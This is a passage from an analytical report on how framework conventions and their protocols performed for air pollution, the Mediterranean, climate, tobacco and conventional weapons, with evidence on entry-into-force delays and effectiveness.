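The sulphur result depends heavily on the starting year. Isaksen starts in 1980, five years before the Helsinki Protocol existed, reasoning that governments could expect limits once they had signed the convention. Almost the whole gap had opened by 1985. If she starts in 1987, when the protocol took effect, the gap is small and statistically insignificant, so the binding duty itself seems to have added little. Perhaps the convention and the talks that followed persuaded governments to act early, or perhaps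 the governments that later ratified were those that had already begun cutting emissions for domestic reasons. Isaksen acknowledges the second possibility, and a twin that matches a country's emissions up to 1980 cannot rule it out.

The Oslo Protocol was more scientific, but it may not have required countries to go further beyond their own interests. In 2003 Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta compared its targets with the cuts each country would have made in its own interest, taking the others' emissions as given. In their model the two were very close. Governments could use critical loads to see where a cut would do the most good, but this gave them no new reason to pay for protecting another country's lakes.

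Defenders of the convention reply that its main benefit was monitoring and learning. Syke credits the fall in emissions to successful cooperation between scientists and policymakers. EMEP showed governments how much of their acid rain came from domestic sources and how much they were exporting, and a government that learns its own power stations are damaging its forests may act without a treaty limit. Most of the statistical studies could not have detected this influence, because their comparison countries were nearly all European members of the same convention, with the same data and meetings. If learning reduced emissions in those countries too, comparing ratifiers with them would understate the convention's effect.

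This is a plausible defence of the convention, though not of the protocols' binding limits. It is also hard to test, and since EMEP came before the convention, governments might have learned much the same from a monitoring agreement alone. EMEP contributed most clearly to the Oslo Protocol, because nobody could have calculated the protocol's ceilings without EMEP's estimates of which countries were polluting which others.

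### The Mediterranean rule of joining at least one protocol

UNEP started its Regional Seas Programme in 1974, beginning with the Mediterranean. The coastal states approved an action plan in 1975 and adopted the Barcelona Convention in February 1976, together with two protocols, one on dumping from ships and aircraft and one on cooperation in pollution emergencies. Other regions copied the model, and more than 143 countries now take part in 18 regional seas conventions and action plans, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–5 December 2025* (2025).

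The Mediterranean convention's general duties are about as loose as those in the air pollution convention. Parties must take "all appropriate measures" against each source of pollution. But under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1976 Convention for the Protection of the Mediterranean Sea Against Pollution* (1976), a state can join the convention only if it also joins at least one protocol. A 1980 weapons convention has the same rule, but with a minimum of two. The Mediterranean convention could not enter into force before its first protocol did, and a party that leaves its last protocol automatically leaves the convention. The air convention has no such rule, and by 2018 Iceland and Turkey had joined it without accepting any of its limits on sulphur, nitrogen oxides or VOCs.

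The rule's weakness is that each government chooses which protocol to join. REMPEC (2025), the convention's centre for marine pollution emergencies, reports that in February 2025, 17 of the 22 parties belonged to the 2002 protocol on preventing ship pollution and handling emergencies, and the other five belonged to the 1976 emergency protocol that it replaced. All 22 therefore satisfied the rule by agreeing to cooperate on oil spills, which most coastal states would want to do anyway. After that, the rule gives a government no reason to accept a more demanding protocol.

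| Protocol | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Dumping from ships and aircraft | 1976 | 1978 |
| Pollution emergencies | 1976 | 1978 |
| Pollution from land | 1980 | 1983 |
| Specially protected areas | 1982 | 1986 |
| Offshore oil and gas | 1994 | 2011 |
| Hazardous waste | 1996 | 2008 |
| Coastal zone management | 2008 | 2011 |

The first four protocols each entered into force within about four years of adoption. The one on pollution from land took only three, even though it affects the most industries, but it left common emission standards for the parties to work out later. The offshore protocol took 17 years, although it needed just six ratifications. REMPEC's *A discussion document on methods to encourage ratification of the Mediterranean Offshore* (2023) lists them as Tunisia in 1998, then Morocco, Albania, Libya and Cyprus, and Syria in February 2011. Only the European Union and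 Croatia have joined since.

This protocol requires governments to license drilling, inspect installations, ensure that operators remove disused ones, and provide for liability. REMPEC suggests that some governments may lack the capacity to do this, or may think their national laws make the protocol redundant. These are guesses, and in 2023 REMPEC was still proposing a survey to find out why they have not ratified. Its figures on oil and gas fields point to a simpler explanation. Italy and Egypt together had about two thirds of the Mediterranean's 323 offshore fields in 2020, and neither has ratified. The countries that have ratified had 70. The EU has joined the protocol, but its membership affects Italy only indirectly, through EU law.

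Quick entry into force doesn't guarantee wide participation either. The coastal zone protocol took effect in three years, but it gained its 13th party, Italy, only in early 2026, according to PAP/RAC's *Italy ratifies ICZM Protocol, becoming the 13th Party under the Barcelona Convention* (2026).

Changes to annexes, which need only a three-quarters vote and no ratification, are much faster. In December 2025 the parties changed two annexes to the protocol on protected areas and biodiversity, and the changes were in force by 4 May 2026, according to UNEP/MAP's *Entry into Force of the Amendments to the Barcelona Convention SPA/BD Protocol* (2026).

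*50 years of the Mediterranean Action Plan* (Rochette, 2025) finds that governments "appear reluctant to develop new protocols" on problems such as tourism and adapting to climate change, and that they carry out the existing ones unevenly. Many do not report on what they have done. At their December 2025 meeting, the parties urged those with overdue reports to submit them, if necessary by covering several periods in one report.

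## Climate: a framework whose first binding targets took thirteen years

The diplomats who negotiated the climate convention hoped to repeat the ozone sequence, and the first half went well. The UN General Assembly's *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1990) gave them a mandate that December, and governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change on 9 May 1992, less than seventeen months later, compared with nearly four years for the ozone convention. But the first binding targets for greenhouse gases, in the Kyoto Protocol, did not enter into force until February 2005, almost thirteen years after states adopted the convention.

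That figure understates the delay, because Kyoto's targets applied to emissions from 2008 to 2012. Seventeen years passed between the mandate and the first year in which a limit applied, compared with about eight for ozone.

| Step | Agreed | In force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | May 1992 | March 1994 | Developed countries aim to return to 1990 emissions |
| Berlin Mandate | April 1995 | Not a treaty | Opens talks on targets for developed countries only |
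| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | Binding targets for 2008–2012, about 5% below 1990 overall |
| Copenhagen Accord | December 2009 | Never adopted | Political statement with voluntary pledges |
| Doha Amendment to Kyoto | December 2012 | December 2020 | Targets for 2013–2020, for fewer countries |
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | Every country sets its own pledge |

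### The aim for 2000 and the two lists

The convention (United Nations, 1992) obliges every party to publish an inventory of its emissions and adopt a national programme for limiting them. Article 4(2) goes further for developed countries, but its wording is evasive. One subparagraph recognises that a return to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the decade would help. The next requires governments to report on their policies "with the aim of returning" to 1990 levels. The date and the baseline are thus in separate subparagraphs, and neither obliges a government to reach the target. The European Community wanted emissions back at 1990 levels by 2000, but the United States had refused a binding target, and the Community accepted a non-binding aim so that the United States would join.

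Developed countries as a group emitted less in 2000 than in 1990, mainly because industry in the former communist countries had collapsed. American emissions rose about 14% over the same period.

According to *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge 2024), the negotiators knew that these commitments were weak. They therefore required the first conference of the parties (COP) to review whether the commitments were adequate. The ozone convention had no such clause.

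The convention also lists some countries by name in two annexes. Annex I contains 35 countries and the European Economic Community. Most were members of the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich economies, and the rest were former communist states in Europe. Annex II contains only the OECD group, which must also help developing countries pay for what they do under the convention. Countries in neither annex have only the general duties.

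The parties can move a country onto or off a list only with that country's approval. A country may volunteer for the Annex I commitments, but no level of income or emissions triggers them. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, developing countries lost their ten-year delay if their consumption of the controlled chemicals per person rose too high. South Korea and Mexico remained outside Annex I even after joining the OECD in the 1990s. Turkey was on both lists and stayed out of the convention until the other parties agreed in 2001 to take it off Annex II.

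### The voting rule that states never adopted

The convention left its voting rules to the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, which had to adopt them by consensus. The secretariat's draft followed the usual United Nations pattern of consensus, with a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Oil-exporting states, led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, objected. They wanted consensus for protocols in particular, because a protocol was the most likely source of binding cuts. Depledge describes lobbyists with links to fossil fuel companies passing notes to their delegations during meetings, until the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor. The United States and some European governments were also an obstacle, because they insisted on consensus for decisions about money, where developing countries would have outvoted them.

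A state that opposed voting could thus block the voting rule, which would have ended its veto. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) prints the rival versions of rule 42, on voting, in square brackets, where they remain. The parties apply all the other draft rules as if they had adopted them.

The convention does allow a three-quarters vote on amendments to its own text. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed using this power to write a voting rule into the convention, but they never gathered enough support. Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP we need* that the parties put the proposal on hold again when they met on 9 November 2026.

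The parties have not defined consensus either. Governments adopted the convention itself while several delegations waved their nameplates to object. In 2010 the Mexican president of the conference overruled Bolivia's objection, and in 2012 the Qatari president ignored Russia's. But in 2009 six countries prevented the adoption of the Copenhagen Accord. Whether an objection succeeds seems to depend on who makes it and who is chairing.

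States that want stronger rules can use the veto too. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that at the COP in Antalya in November 2026, the EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the main political text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), and count more than 100 developing countries that did not support the fossil fuel wording it wanted. If their count is right, a two-thirds vote would not have produced that wording, and might have passed the weaker text over European objections.

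Depledge concedes that the lack of a voting rule did not stop states from adopting the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement. It did less visible harm, because the parties watered down or postponed decisions when a handful of governments objected.

### How the lists outlasted the convention's other compromises

At the Berlin meeting, governments broadly agreed that the developed countries' commitments were inadequate. The small island states and Germany had already proposed draft protocols. The parties adopted the Berlin Mandate, a decision to negotiate numerical targets for Annex I countries with dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. The mandate ruled out new commitments for all other countries, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Developing countries argued that the rich countries had caused most of the problem and could better afford to address it, and that their priority was ending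 poverty (India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*).

The Kyoto Protocol followed in December 1997. It set emissions targets of 8% below 1990 levels for the European Community, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8% more. No developing country had a target.

Five months earlier, the US Senate had resolved by 95 votes to none that the United States should not sign a treaty that limited its emissions unless developing countries also took on specific commitments in the same period. President Clinton signed the Protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. To enter into force, the Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including Annex I countries with at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted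 for 36% of those emissions and Russia for 17%, so without the United States, the remaining countries could reach 55% only if Russia ratified, which it did in November 2004.

By the time the targets applied, the lists of countries no longer matched the pattern of emissions. Annex I countries produced about two thirds of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990, but China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in the mid-2000s. Talks on further Kyoto targets, which began in 2005, again concerned only "Parties included in Annex I", according to the agenda in a UNFCCC meeting report. In 2007 governments began parallel talks on action by all countries.

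The two sets of talks were meant to produce an agreement in Copenhagen. Developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto, the only treaty that set binding targets for rich countries. Japan, Russia and Canada did not want further targets under a treaty that left out both the United States and China. In the last hours, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled on a short political accord. After the six objections, the conference could only "take note" of it. A voting rule could have made the accord an official decision, but the accord still would not have been a treaty with binding targets.

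The Kyoto Protocol continued with a smaller group of countries. Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia took no targets for the second period, 2013–2020. The amendment setting that period's targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

The convention did not legally require any of this. Its text allows new duties for developing countries, and governments made a political decision in 1995 to exclude such duties from the Kyoto talks. The quarrel over fairness would have existed without any lists. But the lists gave more than 100 governments a status they could keep until they chose to give it up, and each new negotiation started from it. A detailed treaty could hardly have fixed the division more firmly. Governments got past it only by working around the lists, without amending the convention. In 2011 they opened talks on an agreement "applicable to all", and the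 resulting Paris Agreement does not use the annexes, though it still distinguishes developed from developing countries.

### Whether Kyoto reduced emissions

All 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto's first period complied, according to Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016). Nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and covered the difference with permits or credits from other countries. Together, the 36 emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their targets allowed, but 2.2 billion of this was "hot air", which arose because former communist countries had targets well above what they were already emitting after their industries shrank. Compliance is therefore weak evidence of how much the treaty required countries to change.

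Studies that try to isolate the Protocol's effect disagree. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2017), Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler used synthetic twins, the method Isaksen applied to the air pollution protocols. They built each country's twin from countries and American states that had no binding target, and found very little evidence that Kyoto had reduced the major emitters' emissions.

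Nada Maamoun, in *The Kyoto Protocol* (2019), found that it had reduced them by about 7% compared with a world without the Protocol. Her method, a generalised form of synthetic control, rests on a model like this:

*Y(i,t) = d(i,t) + b·X(i,t) + λ(i)·f(t) + error*

Here *Y* is the emissions of country *i* in year *t*, and *X* is measurable influences such as income. The term *f(t)* represents shocks common to all countries, such as a change in oil prices, and *λ(i)* is how strongly country *i* reacts to them. The effect of the Protocol is *d*, which is zero for countries without targets. The method estimates *b* and *f* from countries without targets, and *λ* for countries with targets from their emissions before Kyoto. It then predicts what the countries with targets would have emitted without the Protocol. The estimated effect is the average gap between their predicted and actual emissions.

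The two results may be compatible. A 7% reduction could easily be smaller than the error in matching one country to its twin, yet show up in an average over many countries. Neither method can fully separate the Protocol's effect from that of policies European governments would have adopted without it.

Even real cuts in domestic emissions may not have helped the climate much. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007 and also estimated that accepting a target cut a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. But its carbon footprint, which includes the emissions from making its imports, did not change, because it imported more carbon-intensive goods. The ozone parties had addressed this problem with trade restrictions, which Kyoto lacked. However, the study's data end before the targets applied, so they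 measure what governments and companies did in anticipation.

### Could states have agreed on more in 1992?

In *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (2021), Isak Stoddard and colleagues ask why global carbon dioxide emissions were 60% higher than in 1990 after thirty years of climate policy. One reason they give for the delay is the convention's vagueness. Its defenders reply that governments would not have agreed to a stricter text.

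The defenders are probably right about any treaty that included the United States. The European Community and the small island states could have tried a stricter treaty on their own, as Europe eventually did with Kyoto, but Europe was not ready to act alone in 1992. That year the European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy that would take effect only if other OECD countries introduced something similar.

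The dates also suggest that vagueness did not cause most of the delay. Governments agreed on numerical targets to replace the vague aim within six years. Ratifying the protocol that contained them took seven more, largely because the United States rejected a treaty without targets for China and India. American politicians also objected to the cost, so a different division of countries might not have persuaded them. Still, the lists, one of the most precise parts of the convention, probably caused more delay than the vague wording did.

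A more realistic criticism is that the negotiators could have tied the lists to a measure such as income per person and let governments adopt protocols by majority vote, as they did for amendments. The oil exporters would have objected, but they objected to the final text too, and the other governments adopted it anyway. Neither change would have required the United States to accept a target.

### The United States leaves the convention

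The United States notified the UN Secretary-General on 27 February 2026 that it was withdrawing from the convention. It remains a party until 27 February 2027, according to the official notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). No other country has announced that it will leave.

A single notice of withdrawal from the convention also removes a state from every protocol under it and from the Paris Agreement. This rule made no difference for the United States, which never joined the Kyoto Protocol and had already left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026. Both treaties still bind their remaining parties.

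The immediate effects of the US withdrawal are modest, because the US government had already stopped reporting its emissions, attending the talks and paying its share of the secretariat's core budget, normally about 22%. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) quotes several experts who expect little practical change. In October 2026, UNEP projected about 0.1°C more warming than it had a year earlier and linked the increase to the formal American withdrawal, according to Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026). The increase presumably reflects the loss of the American pledge under the Paris Agreement more than the exit from the convention.

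Rejoining Paris will be harder than it was in 2021, when President Biden brought the United States back with a notice that took effect after 30 days and needed no Senate vote. Paris is open only to parties to the convention, so the United States would have to rejoin the convention first. Leaving the convention also weakens the domestic legal argument for joining Paris without the Senate, which rested partly on the idea that Paris merely elaborated a treaty the Senate had already approved.

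American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's unanimous consent of 1992 is still valid. Oona Hathaway of Yale sees a very strong case that a president could rely on it to rejoin the convention, and the United States would then be a party again 90 days after applying. Depledge thinks a new two-thirds vote in the Senate would be necessary. No court has ruled on the question.

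## Tobacco: a framework convention with the substance in its main text

WHO planned its tobacco treaty like the climate convention, with general duties first and protocols later. But the convention governments adopted in 2003 already contained most of the specific duties planned for the protocols, and only one protocol has followed.

### Why WHO chose the framework model

By the 1990s, national laws had been reducing smoking in rich countries for decades. But cigarette companies were expanding in developing countries and eastern Europe, where governments had opened their markets to foreign trade and investment. WHO's constitution allowed it to make treaties, but it had never done so. In 1995 the lawyers Allyn Taylor and Ruth Roemer set out several options for WHO and recommended a framework convention with protocols. *Origins of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Taylor, Roemer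 and Lariviere, 2005) reports that some WHO officials resisted the idea at first. The World Health Assembly voted in 1996 to develop a framework convention.

Munzer points out in *20 Years of FCTC* that WHO could instead have promoted a treaty between tobacco-producing and tobacco-consuming countries, or tried to add tobacco to the treaties on narcotic drugs. He considers the framework convention the most flexible of these tools, but warns that it can be "too general and too flimsy" to support immediate action.

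According to *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Burci, 2020), WHO borrowed the framework model from environmental treaties as a compromise. WHO wanted a binding treaty but expected states with strong economic interests in tobacco to refuse strict obligations at the outset. The usual argument for regulating in two stages is scientific uncertainty, which hardly applied here because the harm from smoking had been clear for decades. The economic case for action was also strong, as the World Bank had identified measures in 1999 that would both reduce smoking and increase government revenue.

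### From planned protocols to the main text

The Assembly's working group first met in October 1999, and WHO (2000) published the group's draft provisions the following April. On advertising, smuggling and the treatment of tobacco dependence, the draft contained a few basic duties and instructed the COP to start preparing a protocol. It also offered a protocol on packaging as an option.

Some delegations wanted to leave still more detail to the protocols, while others wanted more of it in the convention. A majority favoured a "strong but general convention", according to a record in the files of the Hong Kong Legislative Council, and some countries warned that too many specific obligations could deter governments from supporting it.

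The convention nevertheless became more specific. Some delegations had hoped to negotiate protocols alongside it, but the Assembly told the negotiating body to concentrate on the convention. If a government wanted rules on packaging soon, it therefore had good reason to press for them in the main text.

The talks nearly failed. After four of the six negotiating sessions, delegates had agreed on almost none of the text. Burci blames this partly on health officials who had never negotiated a treaty and refused to weaken their proposals. Other delegations responded with very weak proposals. In June 2002 the chairman replaced the accumulated drafts with his own text, and governments settled the rest in the last two sessions, giving up an unconditional advertising ban among other concessions. They had agreed early on to focus on reducing demand, which reassured developing countries that grew tobacco.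 The Assembly adopted the convention by consensus on 21 May 2003.

| Subject | Draft of April 2000 | Convention of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | A ban on advertising to children, or "appropriate restrictions"; a protocol to follow | A comprehensive ban, as far as the constitution allows |
| Packaging | Health warnings, with details in an annex or protocol | Warnings on at least 30% of the main faces of the pack |
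| Smoke | A general duty to protect non-smokers, or a list of smoke-free places | Protection in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places |
| Tax | Excise of at least two thirds of the pack price | Tax measures that governments "may" take |
| Smuggling | Basic duties; a protocol to follow | More detailed duties, such as marking packs to show their origin |
| Treatment of dependence | Basic duties; a protocol to follow | A duty to promote quitting and adequate treatment |

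### Binding duties and optional taxes

Under Article 11 of the convention, each party must require health warnings on tobacco packs within three years of the convention entering into force for that party (WHO, 2003). The warnings "should" cover half or more of the main display areas and must cover at least 30%. By the same deadline, parties must prevent packaging that falsely suggests one product is less harmful than another. They can decide whether words such as "light" and "mild" do this, since the convention states only that misleading terms "may include" them.

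A government has five years to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship, "in accordance with its constitution or constitutional principles". If its constitution does not permit a complete ban, perhaps because it protects commercial speech, the government must apply restrictions instead. Governments could abuse this exception, because the convention sets up no body to decide whether a constitution really prevents a ban. But even a government that relies on the exception must prohibit misleading advertising and require health warnings on the rest.

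Article 8 requires "effective" measures to protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places. It sets no deadline and doesn't specify whether a separate smoking room is enough.

The tax article is far weaker. It recognises that taxes are an effective way to reduce smoking, but affirms each government's sovereign right to set its own. Governments "should" adopt measures which "may include" tax policies, and their only firm duty is to report tax rates and trends in consumption. The working group had proposed a minimum excise, but some delegations thought it was too early to fix a percentage or that tax did not belong in the convention.

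Burci calls the tobacco convention a "mixed instrument" because a few articles need further elaboration but most are specific enough for governments to carry out at once. It is a hybrid convention, the type that Villalobos and Maas favour for AI. Burci finds it striking that most of the measures are domestic and that governments could have adopted them without a treaty. Governments wanted agreed benchmarks that the industry would find harder to attack, and health ministries wanted an international obligation to cite when arguing with other ministries.

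The convention also prohibits reservations. The United States argued that it could hardly win approval at home without them, but other governments refused to allow them because they had already made so many compromises in the text. The United States signed the convention in 2004 but has never ratified it.

### The only protocol

The convention entered into force on 27 February 2005, 21 months after its adoption and less than six years after the Assembly had set up the negotiating body in May 1999. Parties had to protect people from tobacco smoke from that date, and the first parties had until February 2008 to put warnings on packs. The first specific duties took effect nearly nine years after the Assembly's 1996 vote, about as long as the ozone limits took.

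The protocol on illicit trade took much longer. Negotiators expected it to be fairly easy, since nearly every government dislikes smuggling, and Burci notes that they saw it as a good test of the framework approach. The talks took almost four years, partly because it was hard to design a system for tracking cigarettes from factory to shop without relying on the tobacco companies. The parties adopted the protocol in November 2012. Like the convention, it needed 40 parties to enter into force, as UICC's *New international protocol adopted to combat illicit trade in tobacco products* reports, and it did so only in September 2018.

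In January 2020 the protocol had 58 parties and the convention had 181. In March 2026 the convention had 183, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *WHO FCTC Overview Guidelines 2026* (2026).

If negotiators had left warnings and advertising to protocols, those rules might have arrived as late as the illicit trade protocol and bound as few states. The comparison is imperfect because that protocol requires licensing, tracking systems, new criminal offences and help with extradition, so customs, police and justice ministries must all act before a government can comply. A protocol on pack warnings would have been simpler, but it would still have needed a second round of ratifications, during which cigarette companies could have lobbied each government again.

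### Guidelines in place of protocols

The 2000 draft would have required the COP to begin work on an advertising protocol. Article 13(8) of the final text, reproduced in WHO (2003), requires the parties only to consider a protocol, and limits it to cross-border advertising. At their first meeting, in 2006, the parties asked experts to prepare outlines for this protocol and the one on illicit trade. A year later they opened negotiations only on illicit trade and decided to address cross-border advertising in guidelines. They added more specific guidelines on cross-border advertising in 2024.

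The proposed protocol probably lost support because it would have added little to the convention. Parties must already ban or restrict advertising that originates on their territory, and they may ban advertising that enters from abroad. Constitutional limits on restricting advertising would also have kept some governments from accepting anything stricter.

The parties have used guidelines for much of the work that WHO intended for protocols. Experts and government representatives review the evidence and negotiate a draft, which the COP adopts by consensus. By March 2026 the parties had adopted eight sets, on subjects including packaging, smoke-free places, tax and the industry's influence on policy. The guidelines on Article 8, for example, call for comprehensive smoke-free laws within five years, a deadline that the article itself lacks.

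This route avoids ratification, so every party receives the same guidance at once. The convention has no similarly quick way to change binding rules. Amendments need consensus or, failing that, at least a three-quarters vote, and then acceptance by two thirds of the parties. Annexes go through the same procedure, although many treaties let parties change them more easily.

Guidelines are not binding, but courts may give them weight. Burci argues that they may count as a "subsequent agreement" between the parties, which treaty law recognises as an aid to interpretation. If so, a government that allows smoking in most offices would find it harder to argue that its measures are "effective". Even then, the tax guidelines could not turn measures that governments "may" take into a duty to raise taxes.

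The convention has also helped countries defend their tobacco laws against legal challenges. Philip Morris challenged Uruguay under an investment treaty after the country required warnings on 80% of the pack and allowed only one version of each brand. The tribunal ruled for Uruguay in 2016. In 2018 a World Trade Organization panel rejected complaints against Australia's plain packaging law. Both countries' laws went well beyond the convention's minimum. According to Burci, courts and tribunals have accepted the convention as evidence of a global consensus that such measures are legitimate and proportionate.

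### Whether the convention reduced smoking

Smoking has declined in most countries since 2005, but it was already declining in many of them. The most direct evidence on the convention's measures comes from Gravely, Giovino and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention*, who studied 126 countries. They counted how many of five measures each country had adopted in the strictest form that WHO tracks: taxes of at least 75% of the retail price, completely smoke-free public places, large pictorial warnings, a full advertising ban, and subsidised help with quitting. They then estimated a relationship of this form:

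*ΔS = a + b·ΔM + controls + error*

Here *ΔS* is the change in the percentage of people who smoked between 2005 and 2015, and *ΔM* is the change in the number of strict measures between 2007 and 2014. Each additional measure was associated with a fall in smoking of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 points after controlling for region, income and membership of the convention. Countries that adopt strict laws may differ in ways the controls don't capture, such as public hostility to smoking, so the measures may have had a smaller effect.

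Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, asked instead whether the treaty had changed the world trend. They collected cigarette consumption figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which accounted for over 95% of the world's consumption. They first used an interrupted time series to look for a break after 2003 in the yearly change in cigarettes per adult. In a second test, they predicted consumption after 2003 from each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and human development. Neither test showed that the global decline had sped up, and the results were much the same when they dated the treaty's effect from 1999 or from each country's ratification.

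The second test showed that by 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Rising incomes made cigarettes affordable to more people in poorer countries. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies may also have moved their marketing there as rich countries tightened their rules. If so, the convention could have unintentionally increased smoking in some places.

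Both studies can be right, because a measure can work where governments adopt it without changing the world total much. In Gravely and colleagues' data, the average country had about 0.25 strict measures in 2007 and 1.04 in 2014. Multiplying the increase by 0.94 gives an expected fall in smoking of about three quarters of a percentage point from a starting level of nearly 25%, a relative reduction of about 3%, even if the convention caused every new measure.

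Hoffman and colleagues' second test could not have detected a 3% change in consumption. For 2008, consumption had to differ from the prediction by 364 cigarettes per adult to fall outside the 95% range, which would be a 3% change only if the average adult smoked about 33 cigarettes a day. Their result is therefore good evidence against a large global effect in the first decade, but weak evidence against a modest one.

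It is harder to establish how many of the measures resulted from the convention. Parties adopted strict measures more often than non-parties did, but Gravely and colleagues' sample included only ten non-parties, and governments that cared about tobacco control were more likely to join. *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, by an expert group that visited several countries, concluded that ratification had played a major role, especially in poorer countries that previously had very weak rules. This is plausible, although officials responsible for a treaty have reason to give the treaty credit.

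A newer study, *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024), is more favourable. It compared smoking trends in 170 countries, excluding China, for ten years before and after each ratified. It focused on people under 25, who are more likely than older smokers to respond to new policies. Ten years after ratification, smoking in this group was 7.5% lower than if the earlier trend had continued. Paraje and colleagues criticise Hoffman and colleagues for treating 2003, when only five countries had ratified, as the main starting date, and for using trends that began in 1970.

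A serious weakness of their own data is that many countries survey smoking only occasionally. The dataset fills the gaps with modelled estimates, and this smoothing can hide or distort the breaks in trend that the method is meant to detect. Paraje and colleagues report similar results for countries with more surveys. But their results by income are nearly the reverse of Hoffman and colleagues'. Youth smoking fell fastest relative to trend in the poorest countries, and its decline slowed in rich ones. The two studies measure different things, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but the difference makes it hard to accept either account of where the convention worked.

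The evidence on tax is more consistent. In the 23 countries where tax's share of the cigarette price rose by at least ten percentage points between 2008 and 2012, the trend in youth smoking improved by 2.1% a year after ratification, compared with 0.7% in the others. These governments may also have taken other strong measures, so tax may not explain the whole difference. Gravely and colleagues describe tax as the most effective way to reduce smoking, but by 2014 only 28 of the 126 countries they studied had reached the 75% level.

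## Conventional weapons: an umbrella treaty with separate protocols

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is an umbrella treaty. Unlike the tobacco convention, which has most of its duties in the main text, the CCW has all its rules on weapons in five protocols, the newest from 2003. Since 2013 its parties have discussed rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. In November 2026 they could not agree even to start negotiating a protocol. Many observers blame the rule that decisions require consensus. If they are right, the failure is weak evidence against umbrella treaties as such.

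### The convention and its five protocols

In December 1977 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a conference on weapons that cause needless suffering or that armies cannot easily aim at soldiers alone. Governments adopted the convention and its first three protocols in October 1980, and all four texts took effect in December 1983, six years after the General Assembly's decision. The first specific duties therefore took effect at the same time as the framework.

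The main text covers which conflicts the rules apply to, how states join and how they add protocols. It provides for no inspections, unlike the chemical weapons treaty of 1993. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols but can choose which. This leaves a gap like the one in the Mediterranean convention. Protocol I bans a weapon that hardly any army wanted, so a reluctant government has to find only one other protocol it can accept. The United States joined in 1995 with Protocols I and II and did not accept the other three until 2009.

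| Protocol | Adopted | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, undetectable fragments | 1980 | 1983 | No weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot show |
| II, mines and booby traps | 1980, amended 1996 | 1983, amended version 1998 | Limits on where and how armies lay mines |
| III, incendiary weapons | 1980 | 1983 | No air attacks with them on military targets among concentrations of civilians |
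| IV, blinding lasers | 1995 | 1998 | No lasers designed to blind people permanently |
| V, explosive remnants of war | 2003 | 2006 | Clear unexploded munitions after the fighting |

Protocol IV, which bans blinding laser weapons, is the convention's best-known success. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had been pressing for a ban since the 1980s. By 1995 the US Army was developing a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale. The Pentagon dropped its opposition that September, and the parties adopted the ban a month later, before any army was regularly using such weapons. The protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

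The ban on blinding lasers is narrow, which helps explain why the major powers accepted it. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or disable sensors, even if the beams sometimes blind people by accident. Campaigners cite the protocol as a precedent for regulating autonomous weapons, but it is an imperfect one because a blinding laser is a single device of modest military value, whereas armies could build autonomy into drones, missiles, ships and many other systems.

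The mine rules were a failure by comparison. In the mid-1990s, mines were killing or injuring an estimated 20,000 or more people a year, mostly civilians. The 1996 amendment to Protocol II required anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find them. At least 90% of mines laid outside fenced and guarded areas also had to destroy themselves within 30 days, with a backup mechanism to ensure that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. Governments could postpone these requirements for up to nine years. Armies could keep laying ordinary long-lived mines in marked minefields, although by the end of the talks around 40 governments wanted a complete ban.

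### Leaving the convention to ban mines and cluster munitions

In October 1996, five months after the parties adopted the amended mine rules, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a total ban. Austria wrote a draft. The governments negotiating it in Oslo could decide by a two-thirds vote, and they refused American requests for an exception in Korea and a long transition period. The United States did not join, and 122 states signed on schedule.

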